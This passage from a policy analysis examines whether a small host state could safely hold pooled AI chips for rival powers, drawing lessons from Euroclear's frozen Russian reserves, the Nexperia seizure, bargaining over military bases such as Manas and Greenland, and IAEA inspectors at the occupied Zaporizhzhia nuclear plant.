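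So far the arrangement has been bearable for the custodian. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports €146 million in direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures, and €2.3 billion in interest earned on the frozen assets. Most of the profit goes to the EU for Ukraine. Belgium benefits too. Coigniez (2026), in *Hoe de bevroren Euroclear-tegoeden voor België zowel een zegen als een vloek*, notes that income from the assets can cover the country's entire aid to Ukraine. That gives the Belgian government another reason to leave the money where it is.

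A Chinese negotiator might draw a different lesson from Belgium's conduct than a European one would. Belgium refused to let its partners spend Russia's money, but it had frozen that money as soon as they agreed on a freeze. If an EU country hosted Chinese chips and China then attacked Taiwan, Beijing would have to expect the host to cut off its access to the chips once the host's partners agreed to it.

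### The Netherlands takes control of a chipmaker

The Dutch government has already intervened in a Chinese-owned chip company, Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, makes billions of simple chips, mostly for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Soon afterwards, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under the control of an outside manager.

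The United States had already put Wingtech on a trade blacklist. Court papers showed that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The day before the minister acted, the United States extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

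China retaliated within days, on 4 October, by banning exports from the Chinese factories that packaged about 70 percent of Nexperia's chips. The chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers can't finish a car without them, and Honda had to cut production in North America within weeks. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year and China began to allow exports again. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in place, and the European and Chinese halves of the company kept arguing over supplies and payments.

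The Dutch government's legal takeover gave it control of the head office but not of the factories in China. A host that seized a chip site could have similar trouble running it if spare parts and software came from the owner's country. The owner, Wingtech, did not get its company back, but China's retaliation did enough damage to make a wealthy government back down. An owner's best protection may be to control something the host needs and cannot quickly replace.

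### How pressure reaches a custodian

Pressure on the custodians in Basel, Brussels and Nijmegen usually came through something they depended on, and nobody sent soldiers. SWIFT's owners needed dollars, and Nexperia's customers needed Chinese factories. The BIS's directors preferred losing a depositor's gold to losing the bank, which depended on the goodwill of central banks on both sides of the coming war.

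A custodian will probably obey whoever can impose the larger and faster penalty on it. Belgium refused to release the Russian reserves because it feared that Russia would bring claims against it, while SWIFT gave in and cut off the Iranian banks because it feared American sanctions more than European fines.

Belgium also had help that a lone host would lack. Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported its call to look for other options, and the EU could raise the money another way. The governments pressing Belgium were allies that did not want to ruin it. If the United States had threatened to cut Euroclear off from the dollar, Belgium might have given in within a week, as SWIFT did. This one successful refusal is therefore weak evidence that a small host could refuse a great power.

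A siting agreement could still make it easier for the host to refuse. The parties could promise to share any losses the host suffered by keeping its word, which is what De Wever wanted from his partners. They could also require the host to keep a large deposit abroad, which it would forfeit if chips went missing, although a patron could offer to cover that loss.

It would also help if the operator needed less from either rival. The fuel bank's donors paid for its first ten years in advance, so no single government can close it by withholding a contribution. A chip site could likewise hold prepaid funds in several currencies and a large stock of spare parts. But it could not easily avoid depending on chip designers, most of which are American, so China would have reason to worry that Washington could do to the operator what it did to SWIFT.

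### Money stays put when a government freezes it

The Russian reserves at Euroclear are ledger entries, so the EU could freeze them overnight with a regulation, and nobody can physically carry them away. Spending them would require banks and courts to accept the transfer, which gave Belgium months to argue about it. Even the Czechoslovak gold changed hands through an entry in the Bank of England's books.

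Chips work for whoever has them and can get past their locks, regardless of who legally owns them. If Maren's parliament voted to freeze the chips, a patron's troops could still fly the best of them out that night. Euroclear's record therefore overstates how safe hardware would be in custody. The uranium in Oskemen is a closer comparison because it could also be carried off, by train for example, but no one has tried to take it.

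Locks that needed both rivals' permission would narrow the gap, because a freeze could then hold even after the building was captured. With today's locks, a freeze order lasts roughly as long as the guards can hold the building. Someone could also secretly use the chips over the network for a long time, just as SWIFT shared records for almost five years before the public heard of it.

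## Could a small host be bribed? What bargaining over foreign military bases shows

Countries that host foreign military bases have often demanded higher rent, and some have expelled a foreign military after a rival power offered them money. An outside power could probably bribe a small country that hosts AI chips in much the same way. Paying the host rent for the chips would make it less willing to take a bribe, but a power that expected the chips to decide an AI race might offer a bribe that no rent could match.

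### Why the host can raise its price

Before a mining company invests, several countries may compete for it, so it can ask for low taxes. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes knowing that the company would rather pay than leave. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), where he applied it to natural resources (Eden 2000). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

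A data center is only partly like a mine. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. Unlike the buildings and power supply, that equipment could be flown out. But it would have to reach the airport by truck, and the host's police could keep it in the country by stopping the trucks.

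Leaving would be expensive even with the host's help. In the Carnegie model, a gigawatt of recent chips earns nearly $2 billion a month, and a new site takes about two years to build even in the UAE. Owners with nowhere else to run their chips might accept a very large rent increase rather than leave.

A longer contract would help only up to a point, because no contract can cover everything. Economists call a contract that leaves some terms for later "incomplete," and Cooley and Spruyt's *Contracting States* applies this idea to deals in which states divide or transfer parts of their sovereignty. Spruyt's *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009) separates three kinds of rights in such deals. Use rights cover the benefits and costs of using an asset, and control rights cover decisions about it, such as whether to sell or destroy it. Residual rights cover any use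 the contract doesn't mention.

Suppose Maren, the invented island state, signs a siting agreement that doesn't mention replacing old chips with faster ones. Five years later the owners want to upgrade. If Maren holds the residual rights, meaning control over anything the agreement doesn't cover, it can refuse or charge for permission. Spruyt expects the holder of these rights to bargain hard in any renegotiation, and he thinks this advantage can matter more than military strength. It has often helped weak countries in talks with the United States over bases.

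Spruyt also expects incomplete contracts to last as long as both sides benefit or neither can find another partner. A host of pooled chips would always have another possible partner, because each rival would be a potential buyer of the other's chips.

Great powers sometimes pay rent to much weaker countries. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia leased its military sites in the new states, although many people had expected it to take them back. Cooley's *Imperial Wreckage* (2000) describes these leases, which covered sites including the Baikonur space center in Kazakhstan and harbors for the Black Sea Fleet. Russia still rents Baikonur, but in 2014 it annexed Crimea, where the fleet had its main harbor, with decades left on the lease.

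### Two powers bid for Manas

The clearest case of two powers bidding for the same host is the American air base at Manas, the airport of Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's capital. *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (Nichol 2009) describes how the rent rose. The United States opened the base in December 2001 for the war in Afghanistan and paid $2 million a year. In 2005 it lost its base in Uzbekistan and moved some of that work to Manas. That October, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev told the Americans to pay far more or leave, and in July 2006 they agreed to pay $17.4 million a year.

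Russia wanted the Americans to leave their air base in Kyrgyzstan. On 3 February 2009 Bakiyev announced in Moscow that he would close it, and at the same meeting Russia promised $1.7 billion for a dam and power station and $450 million for the Kyrgyz budget. The state budget was about $1.1 billion a year, according to AsiaNews' *Kyrgyzstan to close US air base*. Most officials on both sides denied that the aid depended on the closure, but Kyrgyzstan's ambassador in Washington acknowledged that the aid had influenced the decision.

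The Kyrgyz parliament voted on 19 February to close the American base, which gave the Americans six months to leave. In June they agreed to pay $60 million a year, thirty times the original rent. They also promised more than $66 million for the airport and about $50 million in other aid, and the base stayed open under a new name.

Russia had paid the $450 million by then, though it held back the money for the dam. Bakiyev had therefore collected from both sides, but an uprising drove him from office in April 2010.

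Almazbek Atambayev promised to close the base and won the next presidential election. The Moscow Times (2014) reports that Russia had promised another $1 billion in military aid and financing for hydropower, and the last Americans left in June 2014. By then the rent mattered less. The Diplomat's *Kyrgyzstan US relations 10 years after the closure of Manas Air Base* (2024) notes that the economy grew from $1.5 billion to $7.5 billion while the base was open, so the $60 million rent had fallen to less than 1 percent of it. A chip host's rent would also come to matter less unless it grew with the country's economy.

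Ordinary Kyrgyz received little of the money. According to NATO StratCom COE's *US Transit Center at Manas*, most of it went to private companies close to the ruling families, and anger over corruption helped bring down two presidents. A patron trying to bribe a small chip host may likewise need to pay only a president and a few relatives, which costs much less than winning over the public.

### Evictions that money did not prevent

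Money mattered less in Uzbekistan. The United States paid $15 million for the use of the Karshi-Khanabad air base and in 2002 added more than $250 million in military equipment, security aid and export credits, according to Cooley's 2005 article *Base Politics*. In May 2005 Uzbek forces shot demonstrators in the city of Andijon, killing 700 to 800 people by independent estimates. The US government eventually backed an international inquiry and in July supported an airlift of 439 refugees whom Uzbekistan wanted back. Uzbekistan then used a clause in the base agreement to give the Americans 180 days to leave.

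Spruyt notes that Russia had already signaled it would offer a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek affairs. A ruler who fears for his survival may value such a relationship more than rent, and a patron that doesn't scrutinize how he governs gives up little by offering it.

A host can also close a base when no rival is bidding for it. The United States had supported Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines, partly to keep its bases there. After his fall, many Filipinos associated the bases with him, and in September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease for the Subic Bay naval station by one vote. The lease would have paid the Philippines about $200 million a year.

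Niger changed military partners within a year of a coup. Soldiers overthrew the elected president in July 2023, and the new government canceled its military agreement with the United States in March 2024. Russian instructors arrived in April and soon moved into an air base in the capital where American troops were still living. The Americans left by mid-September, taking their weapons but giving up a drone base at Agadez that had cost more than $100 million to build. If a chip site's host changed partners this way, the most valuable equipment might still be there when the new partner arrived.

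Cooley concludes that dictators make unreliable hosts because a base deal depends on the ruler's fortunes, while mature democracies keep deals that their institutions have approved. In 2004 Spain's new government pulled its troops out of Iraq but still let the Americans use their Spanish bases to support the war. In 2003 Turkey's parliament had refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, turning down about $6 billion in grants. Cooley blames an inexperienced ruling party and Turkey's young democratic institutions. But the vote is also encouraging for a chip agreement, because a patron must persuade more people when a decision needs a public vote.

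### A base as a bargaining chip

Iceland was an established democracy when it used an American base as leverage to win a fishing dispute with Britain. Between 1958 and 1976, it extended its fishing limits from 4 to 200 nautical miles and tried to remove British trawlers, which the British navy protected. Icelandic politicians threatened to close the base at Keflavik, which the United States used to track Soviet submarines. NATO governments pressed Britain to settle, and in 1976 Britain accepted terms that kept most of its trawlers out.

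A chip host could similarly threaten to close the site over a trade dispute or a debt, even if it did not intend to follow through. But this leverage lasts only as long as the tenant needs the site. In 2006 the United States withdrew its forces from Keflavik although Iceland wanted them to stay.

Djibouti, on the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, hosts French, American, Japanese, Italian and Chinese military bases and earns rent from several of those countries. A new lease in 2014 raised the American rent from about $38 million to $63 million a year, and China reportedly pays about $20 million. No tenant can make Djibouti poor by leaving, so it is harder to bully. Djibouti has also kept the American and Chinese bases separate for years without handing either to the other side, although soldiers guard both.

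Djibouti was less dependable with a tenant that had no army. The Dubai company DP World built a container terminal there under a 30-year concession signed in 2006. In February 2018 the president ended the concession by decree and the state took over the terminal. A London tribunal ruled that the concession was still valid, but DP World didn't get the terminal back. Private companies that left their chips with a small host would have about as little protection as DP World had, unless their governments were ready to step in.

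### Diego Garcia and Greenland in 2026

Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean with a joint British and American base, is part of the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain governs and Mauritius claims. In a treaty signed in May 2025, Britain recognized Mauritian sovereignty and agreed to pay an average of £101 million a year to keep control of the base for 99 years. Mauritius is still waiting for the payments. E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025) reports that the treaty bars foreign security forces from the outer islands and lets Britain block construction within 24 nautical miles of Diego Garcia. A siting agreement could use similar rules to keep a patron from setting up nearby.

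The treaty has not taken effect. The United States supported it at first but later withdrew its support, amid tension over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let it attack Iran from the island, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). In September 2026 the British defense secretary acknowledged that the deal could not go ahead without American backing. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that the two prime ministers met on 4 November and agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year.

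Mauritius had counted on the rent. allAfrica's *Why the Chagos Islands Deal Is Delayed* explains that without it the government can't close its budget deficit or keep promises to voters, and Mauritius has threatened to sue. A chip host that depended this much on rent would be easy to bribe. If one rival delayed its payments for a year over an unrelated dispute, the other could offer to pay the missing money.

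The United States got what it wanted in Greenland, a self-governing territory of its ally Denmark, mostly by pressure. President Trump threatened for months to take the island by force (WVIA's *U.S. and Denmark reach deal to build U.S. military presence in Greenland*, 2026). In September 2026 the three governments signed an agreement that lets the United States add two bases to the one it has. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to 0 (CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*). Greenland's parliament had already approved it, with 16 votes in favor and seven abstentions (Hindustan Times' *Denmark's parliament unanimously ratifies Greenland security deal with US*).

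The article on bases in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* sets no rent but promises Greenlandic firms as many of the base contracts as they can handle.

The agreement also leaves Greenland with few residual rights. It has no end date, and Percival (2026) reports in *Trump secures Greenland military deal* that the parties can change it only by mutual consent. It would still bind Greenland after independence. *US to build 2 military bases in southern and eastern Greenland* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that investors from outside NATO, its partners and the European Union may not gain control or significant influence in particularly sensitive sectors unless the parties agree that there is no threat. Kyrgyzstan could raise its price because it could close the base at six months' notice, an option Greenland has given up.

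A permanent agreement doesn't necessarily end the bargaining. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a Copenhagen professor, expects the Greenland agreement to be more of a beginning than an end, with the United States asking for a larger say over security and resources (Mediafax, *Danemarca aprobă în unanimitate acordul lui Trump privind Groenlanda*, 2026). Other experts quoted in the article think the Americans gained few military rights that they didn't already have.

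### When loyalty pays

The host's choice can be written as an inequality. It stays loyal as long as:

future rent + expected penalty > patron's offer + value of the patron's protection

Future rent is what the remaining payments are worth today. A government would usually rather have money now than later, so each payment counts for less the further away it is, at a yearly discount rate *r*. For a fixed rent over *n* years:

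future rent = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) ÷ *r*

The discount rate makes a large difference over long periods. The Diego Garcia payments add up to about £10 billion over 99 years, but they are usually valued at £3.4 billion because distant payments are discounted so heavily.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the host suffers it. The patron's protection includes any harm the host avoids by giving in, so a threat like the one against Greenland counts on the right-hand side, along with the money.

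Suppose Maren hosts a one-gigawatt site with about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Assume its economy produces roughly $35 billion a year, like that of Iceland, which has about as many people. At Huang's figure, the site cost about one and a half times Maren's annual output.

Suppose the rent is $1 billion a year, just under 3 percent of Maren's economy, for 20 years. Maren also keeps $5 billion in an account abroad. If it hands over the chips, it has an 80 percent chance of losing that money, so the expected penalty is $4 billion. A patron offers $10 billion, or $25,000 for each resident, along with protection that Maren values at $3 billion. These amounts are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

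| Situation | Future rent ($bn) | Rent plus penalty ($bn) | Offer plus protection ($bn) | Does Maren stay loyal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5 percent | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13 | Yes |
| Discount rate of 15 percent | 6.3 | 10.3 | 13 | No |
| Government expects to lose office in four years | 3.5 | 7.5 | 13 | No |
| 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses within ten years | 7.4 | 11.4 | 13 | No |
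| Rent falls 30 percent a year with the chips' value | 2.9 | 6.9 | 13 | No |
| Three years later, with fixed rent and no new chips | 11.3 | 15.3 | 6.4 | Yes |

Every row below the first uses a 5 percent discount rate, except the row that changes the rate. A poor government that has to borrow at 15 percent would take the bribe, and so would one that expected to lose the next election and didn't care what its successors earned. The 48 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A, spread evenly over the years. A host that believed that estimate would have reason to sell before the rent stopped.

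As the chips lose value, the host's reason to stay loyal can weaken or strengthen, depending on how the rent is set. If the owners tie the rent to the chips' value, the host soon has little rent left to lose. If the rent is fixed and nobody adds new chips, the patron's offer shrinks faster than the remaining rent, and after three years the host has a much stronger reason to stay loyal. The risk of disloyalty is therefore highest just after new chips arrive, and it rises again with every upgrade.

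A patron might offer more than this example assumes. At the Carnegie model's prices, the site earns about $24 billion a year, and a patron might pay that much for a year's use. To beat such an offer, Maren's rent would have to be about $1.85 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of its economy. The owners could afford this, since it is less than 8 percent of the site's income. But a government that expected to win an AI race with the chips might pay several times their commercial value, and the rent couldn't be raised enough to beat that offer. Chips in storage earn nothing, so somebody else would have to fund their rent.

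### Where the comparison with bases breaks down

A foreign base needs the host's consent every day, because its aircraft cross the host's airspace and its fuel and workers usually come through the host's towns. The host can obstruct the base's operations if the tenant stops paying, and the tenant can leave if the host asks too much. Many of these deals survive quarrels because both sides expect to bargain again.

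A host can hand over chips with effects it can't undo. At the rate assumed earlier for Maren's smaller site, 670,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. If the host changed its mind a week later, the patron would still have the trained model. At Manas, the United States had twenty weeks to make a better offer between the announcement of the closure and the new agreement. The victim of a chip handover might learn of it only after the model had been trained, too late to prevent that with a better offer.

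Russia also cared more about getting the Americans out of Manas than about getting the base for itself, since it already had one nearby at Kant. A chip patron would want the site for itself, so the military base cases probably understate how much it would pay.

An open sale of the chips would be harder to arrange than a deal over a base, because once the patron has the chips, the host has nothing left to sell and the patron has little reason to finish paying. A sensible host would remember the dam that Russia didn't fund and ask for the whole sum in advance. The patron would then worry that the host might take the money and do nothing, as Bakiyev nearly did.

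They could get around this by trading in small amounts. Each month the host gives the patron some of the computing time over the network and the patron pays for it, and either can stop if the other cheats. A secret bribe could also cost the patron much less than an open one, because the host keeps collecting its lawful rent unless somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is only 20 percent, Maren's expected loss from disloyalty is a fifth of $16.5 billion, so about $3.3 billion in money and protection would be enough to bribe it.

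### Escrow, shared rent and automatic penalties

One remedy is escrow, in which an outside bank holds the rent and releases it only while the chips are where they should be. If the bank withheld half of Maren's yearly $1 billion until the end of the agreement, Maren would have $5 billion at stake after ten years, plus interest. But it would have almost nothing at stake in the first year, when the chips are most valuable, so the owners would have to fill the account before the first chip arrived.

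The account would have to be large. If Maren's government expected only four more years in office and a patron offered $24 billion, the expected penalty would need to be about $23.5 billion, or two-thirds of a year's national output. Maren couldn't deposit that much itself, though companies with $50 billion of equipment at risk might agree to. The bank would then become another custodian that a great power could pressure, as the United States pressured SWIFT, so it would be safer to divide the money among several banks in different countries.

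Collecting rent from both rivals can make a host easier to bribe, even though the arrangement looks fair. Suppose the United States and China each pay Maren $500 million a year, and Maren hands the chips to China. Maren loses only the American half of the rent, because China will keep paying. At a 5 percent discount rate, the rent at stake drops from $12.5 billion to $6.2 billion, and the offer in the example becomes large enough to succeed.

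A host with two payers can also use one to get better terms from the other. Eden and Molot argue in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* that a second wave of foreign companies turns a two-sided bargain with the host government into a three-sided one. Kyrgyzstan had Russian and American bases about 30 kilometers apart, on opposite sides of its capital, and used Russian pressure to raise the American rent.

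A common fund would solve part of this problem. Both rivals would pay into it, neither could pay the host directly, and all payments would stop after a breach, including those from the rival that gained from it. The two governments would also have to promise not to outbid each other, which would be hard to check because a bribe can take the form of a dam, a loan or a purchase order. In 2017, for example, the US Congress let the Defense Department buy from firms in African countries that had signed long-term basing agreements without open competition, according to the Cato Institute. Publishing every large loan and contract between the host and either rival would at least make bribes harder to hide.

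Automatic penalties would make a host more likely to pay for a breach. DP World won rulings in London, but they didn't give it back control of its port. If Maren's deposit went to the injured parties as soon as a named body confirmed that chips were missing, no one would have to sue. The trigger would have to be designed carefully, since a broken camera could otherwise cost an honest host billions of dollars. The rule should also spare a host that was invaded, or the host would have less reason to report the invasion.

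A patron can promise to cover any fine, so the penalties should include losses it can't easily make up for, such as the host losing access to the other rival's markets. Penalizing the patron too would be even better. Each dollar the patron expects to lose through sanctions reduces what it can sensibly offer the host by a dollar. Locks that need both rivals' keys would also reduce the offer, because few governments would pay $10 billion for chips they might not be able to start.

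## Do international inspectors on site prevent a seizure? The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Penalties for taking pooled chips work only if someone notices the chips are gone, and most plans give that job to international inspectors. Their presence might also deter a seizure, since an attacker may not want to force its way past foreign officials. Experience at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine suggests that inspectors can do little to protect a site. Russian forces captured the plant in March 2022 and still hold it, although inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, have worked there since September 2022.

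### How Russia took the plant

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Why a nuclear plant is a big sticking point*, its six reactors can produce 6 GW, enough for a country like Portugal, and met about a quarter of Ukraine's electricity needs before the war.

The plant was under IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors count the fuel, put seals on it and leave cameras running between visits. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) dates Ukraine's safeguards agreement to January 1998 and a stricter protocol to January 2006. Safeguards are meant to catch a government that secretly uses its own material for bombs, and they include no guards or plan for an invasion.

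On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded, the agency's Board of Governors called on Russia to stop all action against Ukraine's nuclear sites. Russian troops attacked the plant that night, set a training building on fire and held the site by morning. On 4 March, Ukraine formally told the agency that it had lost control of all the nuclear material there.

The agency had no permanent mission at the plant at the time, so the case can't show whether resident inspectors would have made Russia hesitate. It does show that cameras, seals and a board resolution didn't make Russia hesitate, and what inspectors can do once an army is inside.

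Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, led the first team across the front line on 1 September 2022, and some of its members stayed. Ukrainian engineers were still running the reactors under Russian guard. They shut down the last working reactor on 11 September, and the plant has not generated electricity since, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026).

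On 5 October, five weeks after the inspectors arrived, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that made the plant Russian state property. A new Russian company took over as operator. The agency's board refused to recognize the claim, but its refusal had no effect at the site.

In May 2023 Grossi presented five principles for the plant to the UN Security Council. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, use it as a base for heavy weapons or for soldiers who could launch an attack, or put its outside power at risk. Its essential equipment should be safe from attack and sabotage, and nobody should undermine these principles. The principles don't mention who should control the plant, which made them easier to put to both governments but also meant that Russia could accept all five and keep occupying the plant.

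### Twenty-eight power failures

A shut-down reactor still needs electricity to pump cooling water around its fuel, which stays hot for years. Ten power lines served the plant before the war, but by the summer of 2025 it relied on one. Whenever that line failed, diesel generators had to run the pumps.

The plant lost all outside power for the ninth time on 4 July 2025, for almost four hours. The tenth loss began on 23 September and lasted a month. It ended after the agency persuaded both armies to stop fighting around the damaged lines so that crews could repair them. This was the first of several local truces.

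The failures then became much more frequent. The IAEA's *Update 348* (2026) dates the 15th to 26 April 2026, and another 13 followed in the next seven months. In October the agency arranged an eighth truce to repair the link to the remaining line. According to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026), fighting had destroyed the repaired equipment again by mid-November. The plant was also short of diesel after running its generators for almost three weeks in August and September.

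The plant lost external power for the 28th time on 25 November. Four diesel generators started, and the operators soon turned off two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing. Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate that the diesel would last more than ten days. On 27 November the agency was still trying to arrange a ninth truce, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

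### What the inspectors could and could not do

The truces are probably the inspectors' greatest achievement. Repair crews could not have worked on the front line without a truce, and the two governments did not trust each other enough to arrange one without the inspectors.

The inspectors have also kept a detailed public record. They visit the control rooms and reactor halls, watch tests of the generators and measure radiation. On 12 July 2025 they heard about 1,000 rounds of small-arms fire from inside the perimeter, and the next day they found casings on the ground around two of the reactors. When a drone reportedly hit a workshop four kilometers away in September 2024, the IAEA asked for access, got it and described the damage.

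The inspectors have also kept track of the nuclear fuel. In the summer of 2025, all the data from the agency's cameras, seals and monitors in Ukraine reached its headquarters. The agency found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material. This is encouraging, but Russia had little reason to switch the cameras off, because it already has thousands of nuclear weapons and doesn't need the plant's fuel. A patron that seized chips in order to use them would have a strong reason to disable the monitoring.

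The inspectors could not get the soldiers to leave. The agency's member states called for the soldiers' withdrawal in 2023, and 63 countries backed a similar resolution in 2026, according to UA.News' *A transformer was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Armed troops and military vehicles remained. Ukrinform's *IAEA reports presence of Russian armed troops, military equipment at Zaporizhzhia* also reports anti-personnel mines between the inner and outer fences in 2024.

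Inspectors also could not go everywhere they asked to. Troops kept them out of the western ends of all six turbine halls, and the plant's managers had barred them from the central warehouse since July 2024. After drones reportedly hit the training center in July 2025, the managers refused to let inspectors see it. Security staff sometimes stopped workers from talking freely to inspectors. The IAEA therefore could not confirm that the plant held no heavy weapons, only that its inspectors had seen none in the places they visited.

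Closing a few rooms to inspectors would matter even more at a chip site. A hall with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in less than two weeks, and inspectors who had seen every other hall would know nothing about it. At Zaporizhzhia, inspectors have been refused access for years without a penalty. A siting agreement would have to treat a refusal as a breach after a few hours.

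The inspectors also depend on the occupier to let them in and out, which leaves them in a poor position to confront it. In the summer of 2025, fighting delayed their replacements, and Grossi met the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, partly to discuss safe travel for his teams.

The inspectors' reports show who holds the plant, but often not who fired on it. The agency usually attributes a broken power line to "military activity", and Russia and Ukraine blame each other. The agency may have to be this vague to stay on speaking terms with both governments. At a chip site, knowing who was using the chips would matter more than knowing who had cut a cable. Inspectors could establish that only if they could still see the machines and the work running on them.

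### A plant that Russia has not been able to run

Russia has had trouble using the captured plant because it lacked enough trained staff, cooling water and grid connections to run it normally. The fighting nearby made all three problems worse.

The plant had about 12,000 workers before the war and about 4,500 by early 2024, after many had fled or refused to sign contracts with the Russian operator. Recruitment was still hard in 2025 because of the front line, and maintenance was less thorough than in normal times.

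The plant lost its main source of cooling water in June 2023, when an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam downstream and the reservoir drained. Wells now supply up to 300 cubic meters an hour, which is enough for reactors in cold shutdown, when the water around the fuel is below boiling point, but far too little for them to generate electricity. The managers want to build a pumping station that could supply one reactor, or possibly two, but they expect to start construction only after the war.

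The plant's last working power lines came from Ukrainian-held territory, so Russia has depended on Ukraine's grid to keep the fuel cool. Russia was building lines in the occupied south to connect the plant to its own grid, according to a Greenpeace report that The Spokesman-Review cites. In June 2025, Russia's nuclear regulator began inspecting two of the reactors for Russian licenses.

Even shut down, the plant has been useful to Russia because it denies Ukraine a large source of electricity and can be used in bargaining. Lebanon24's *لماذا تُعدّ محطة زابوريجيا نقطة خلاف رئيسية في خطة السلام الأوكرانية*, which retells a New York Times article, describes several proposals for running the plant after the war. An American and Russian plan of November 2025 would have restarted it under IAEA supervision and split the electricity between Russia and Ukraine. The United States then proposed that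 all three countries run it together, with the Americans as lead manager.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rejected any joint business with Russia and proposed a joint venture with the United States alone, in which Ukraine would get half the electricity and Washington would decide who got the rest. In March 2025, Russia had called joint operation with any country unacceptable (Tiền Phong, *Nga bác bỏ đề xuất Mỹ kiểm soát nhà máy điện*). Russia also rejected a proposal for full American control and offered to sell Ukraine cheap electricity instead (UNN, *Russia rejects US proposal for control over Zaporizhzhia NPP*). Russia still held the plant in late November 2026 (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026).

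Even Ukraine's offer would have let another government decide who got half of the plant's electricity. A patron that had seized pooled chips could likewise offer to share them under international supervision. Tired negotiators might agree, which would give the patron a lawful share of chips it had taken in breach of the original agreement.

### Chips would be easier to use and safer to switch off

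Maren, the invented island state with 100,000 H100-equivalents, provides a comparison. Suppose a patron's army captures its data center.

| | Zaporizhzhia | Maren's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | Russia can't move it | The patron could fly the chips home |
| Staff needed | Thousands, including trained reactor operators | Probably a few hundred on site, with researchers working from abroad |
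| Danger of damage | Radioactive release that could harm both sides | Fire and lost money, with little danger beyond the site |
| Value when switched off | Denies Ukraine electricity and helps Russia bargain | Denies the owners their chips, which lose most of their value within a few years |
| Time to first use | No electricity for Russia's grid in more than four years | Days if the patron has the keys, longer if it must break the locks |

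Moving the chips would be a large job but not an unusual one for a great power. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips in their servers would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. A large American military transport plane carries up to about 77 tonnes. The move would take about 21 flights by weight alone, and bulky packing would add more.

The most worrying difference is how soon a seizer could use what it took. Ukraine has had years to negotiate over the plant because Russia could not get it working. At the rate assumed earlier, Maren's patron could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations about twelve days after getting past the locks.

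The plant was hard to use because it depended on things the Russian army could not bring with it, such as a full reservoir. A chip site has few such natural dependencies, since a patron can bring turbines, engineers and software. The parties would have to create one, for example by using chips that stop working without a code sent from abroad. This would work only if the locks on the chips were good enough.

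A captured chip site would be easier to deal with than a captured nuclear plant in one respect, because cutting its power harms nobody nearby. A nuclear plant needs electricity to stay safe, so Ukraine has let power flow to Zaporizhzhia while Russia holds it, and the agency works hard to restore the supply when it fails. The inspectors' most useful work there has been arranging truces to repair power lines. At Maren, such a truce would help the patron finish its training run, so the siting agreement should forbid inspectors to arrange one while the site is captured.

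Both sides would also be less restrained at a chip site, because it holds no radioactive material. Ukraine can hardly destroy the reactors to stop Russia from using them, but a rival could bomb a chip site without poisoning the region. A patron would know this and would probably try to fly out the best chips early.

### When the host itself breaks the rules

In Iraq and North Korea the host government was the problem, but Ukraine wanted the inspectors at Zaporizhzhia, and the problem there was a foreign army.

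Iraq had research reactors whose fuel contained highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a secret crash program to extract the uranium and build one bomb within about six months. When inspectors came in November, Iraq had not yet diverted any fuel, so they found none missing. American-led bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after the defection of a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programs.

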